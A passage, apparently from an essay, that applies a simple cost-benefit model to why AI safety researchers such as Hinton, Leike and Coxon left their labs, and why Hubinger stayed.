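| Jan Leike, May 2024 | 0.5 | 2 | −1 | −2.5 |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | 0 | 1 | −1 | −2 |

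Hinton's case is the clearest. His age and his doubts about doing more technical work suggest a low *a*. His reputation would last, so *V* was unlikely to fall quickly. Because he had kept quiet in public while at Google, *W* includes everything he has said since. Staying would have been worthwhile only if he had more than 3 units of influence a year on Google's decisions, and nothing he said suggests he thought he had that much.

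For Leike, *a* is uncertain. His title suggests it was high, but his team could not get the computing power OpenAI had promised. He waited too long if *a* had fallen months earlier, and left too soon if the company was about to give the team what it asked for. With these guesses, staying was justified only if *a* exceeded 3. His *W* is also disputed. Anthropic let him continue his research, but one critic of sending safety-minded people there to win the race noted that the same reasoning had produced OpenAI. Anyone who agrees would put *W* well below 2, and perhaps below zero.

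A successor could probably do Coxon's work equally well, and by his own account of the race it did no good. He has announced no new job, so his *W* is a pure guess. *V′* is the hardest of his figures to judge. He spoke weeks after the Hugging Face attack, when people were ready to listen, and waiting two months for his first shares to vest would have weakened his costly signal. Before he posted, though, anyone estimating *V* from Sharma's departure would have put it very low. With guesses of zero for *a* and 1 for *W*, waiting would have been better only if he had expected *V* to rise by more than 1 a year.

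The guesses rely on the three leavers' own reasons, so they unsurprisingly favour leaving. Hubinger shared much of Coxon's fear but stayed. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, so his own estimate of *a* was presumably far higher than Coxon's. He also made Coxon's resignation more valuable by confirming part of it from inside, which he could not have done if he had resigned a month earlier. The model treats each researcher's choice separately, so it misses that the good one person does by leaving can depend on who has stayed.
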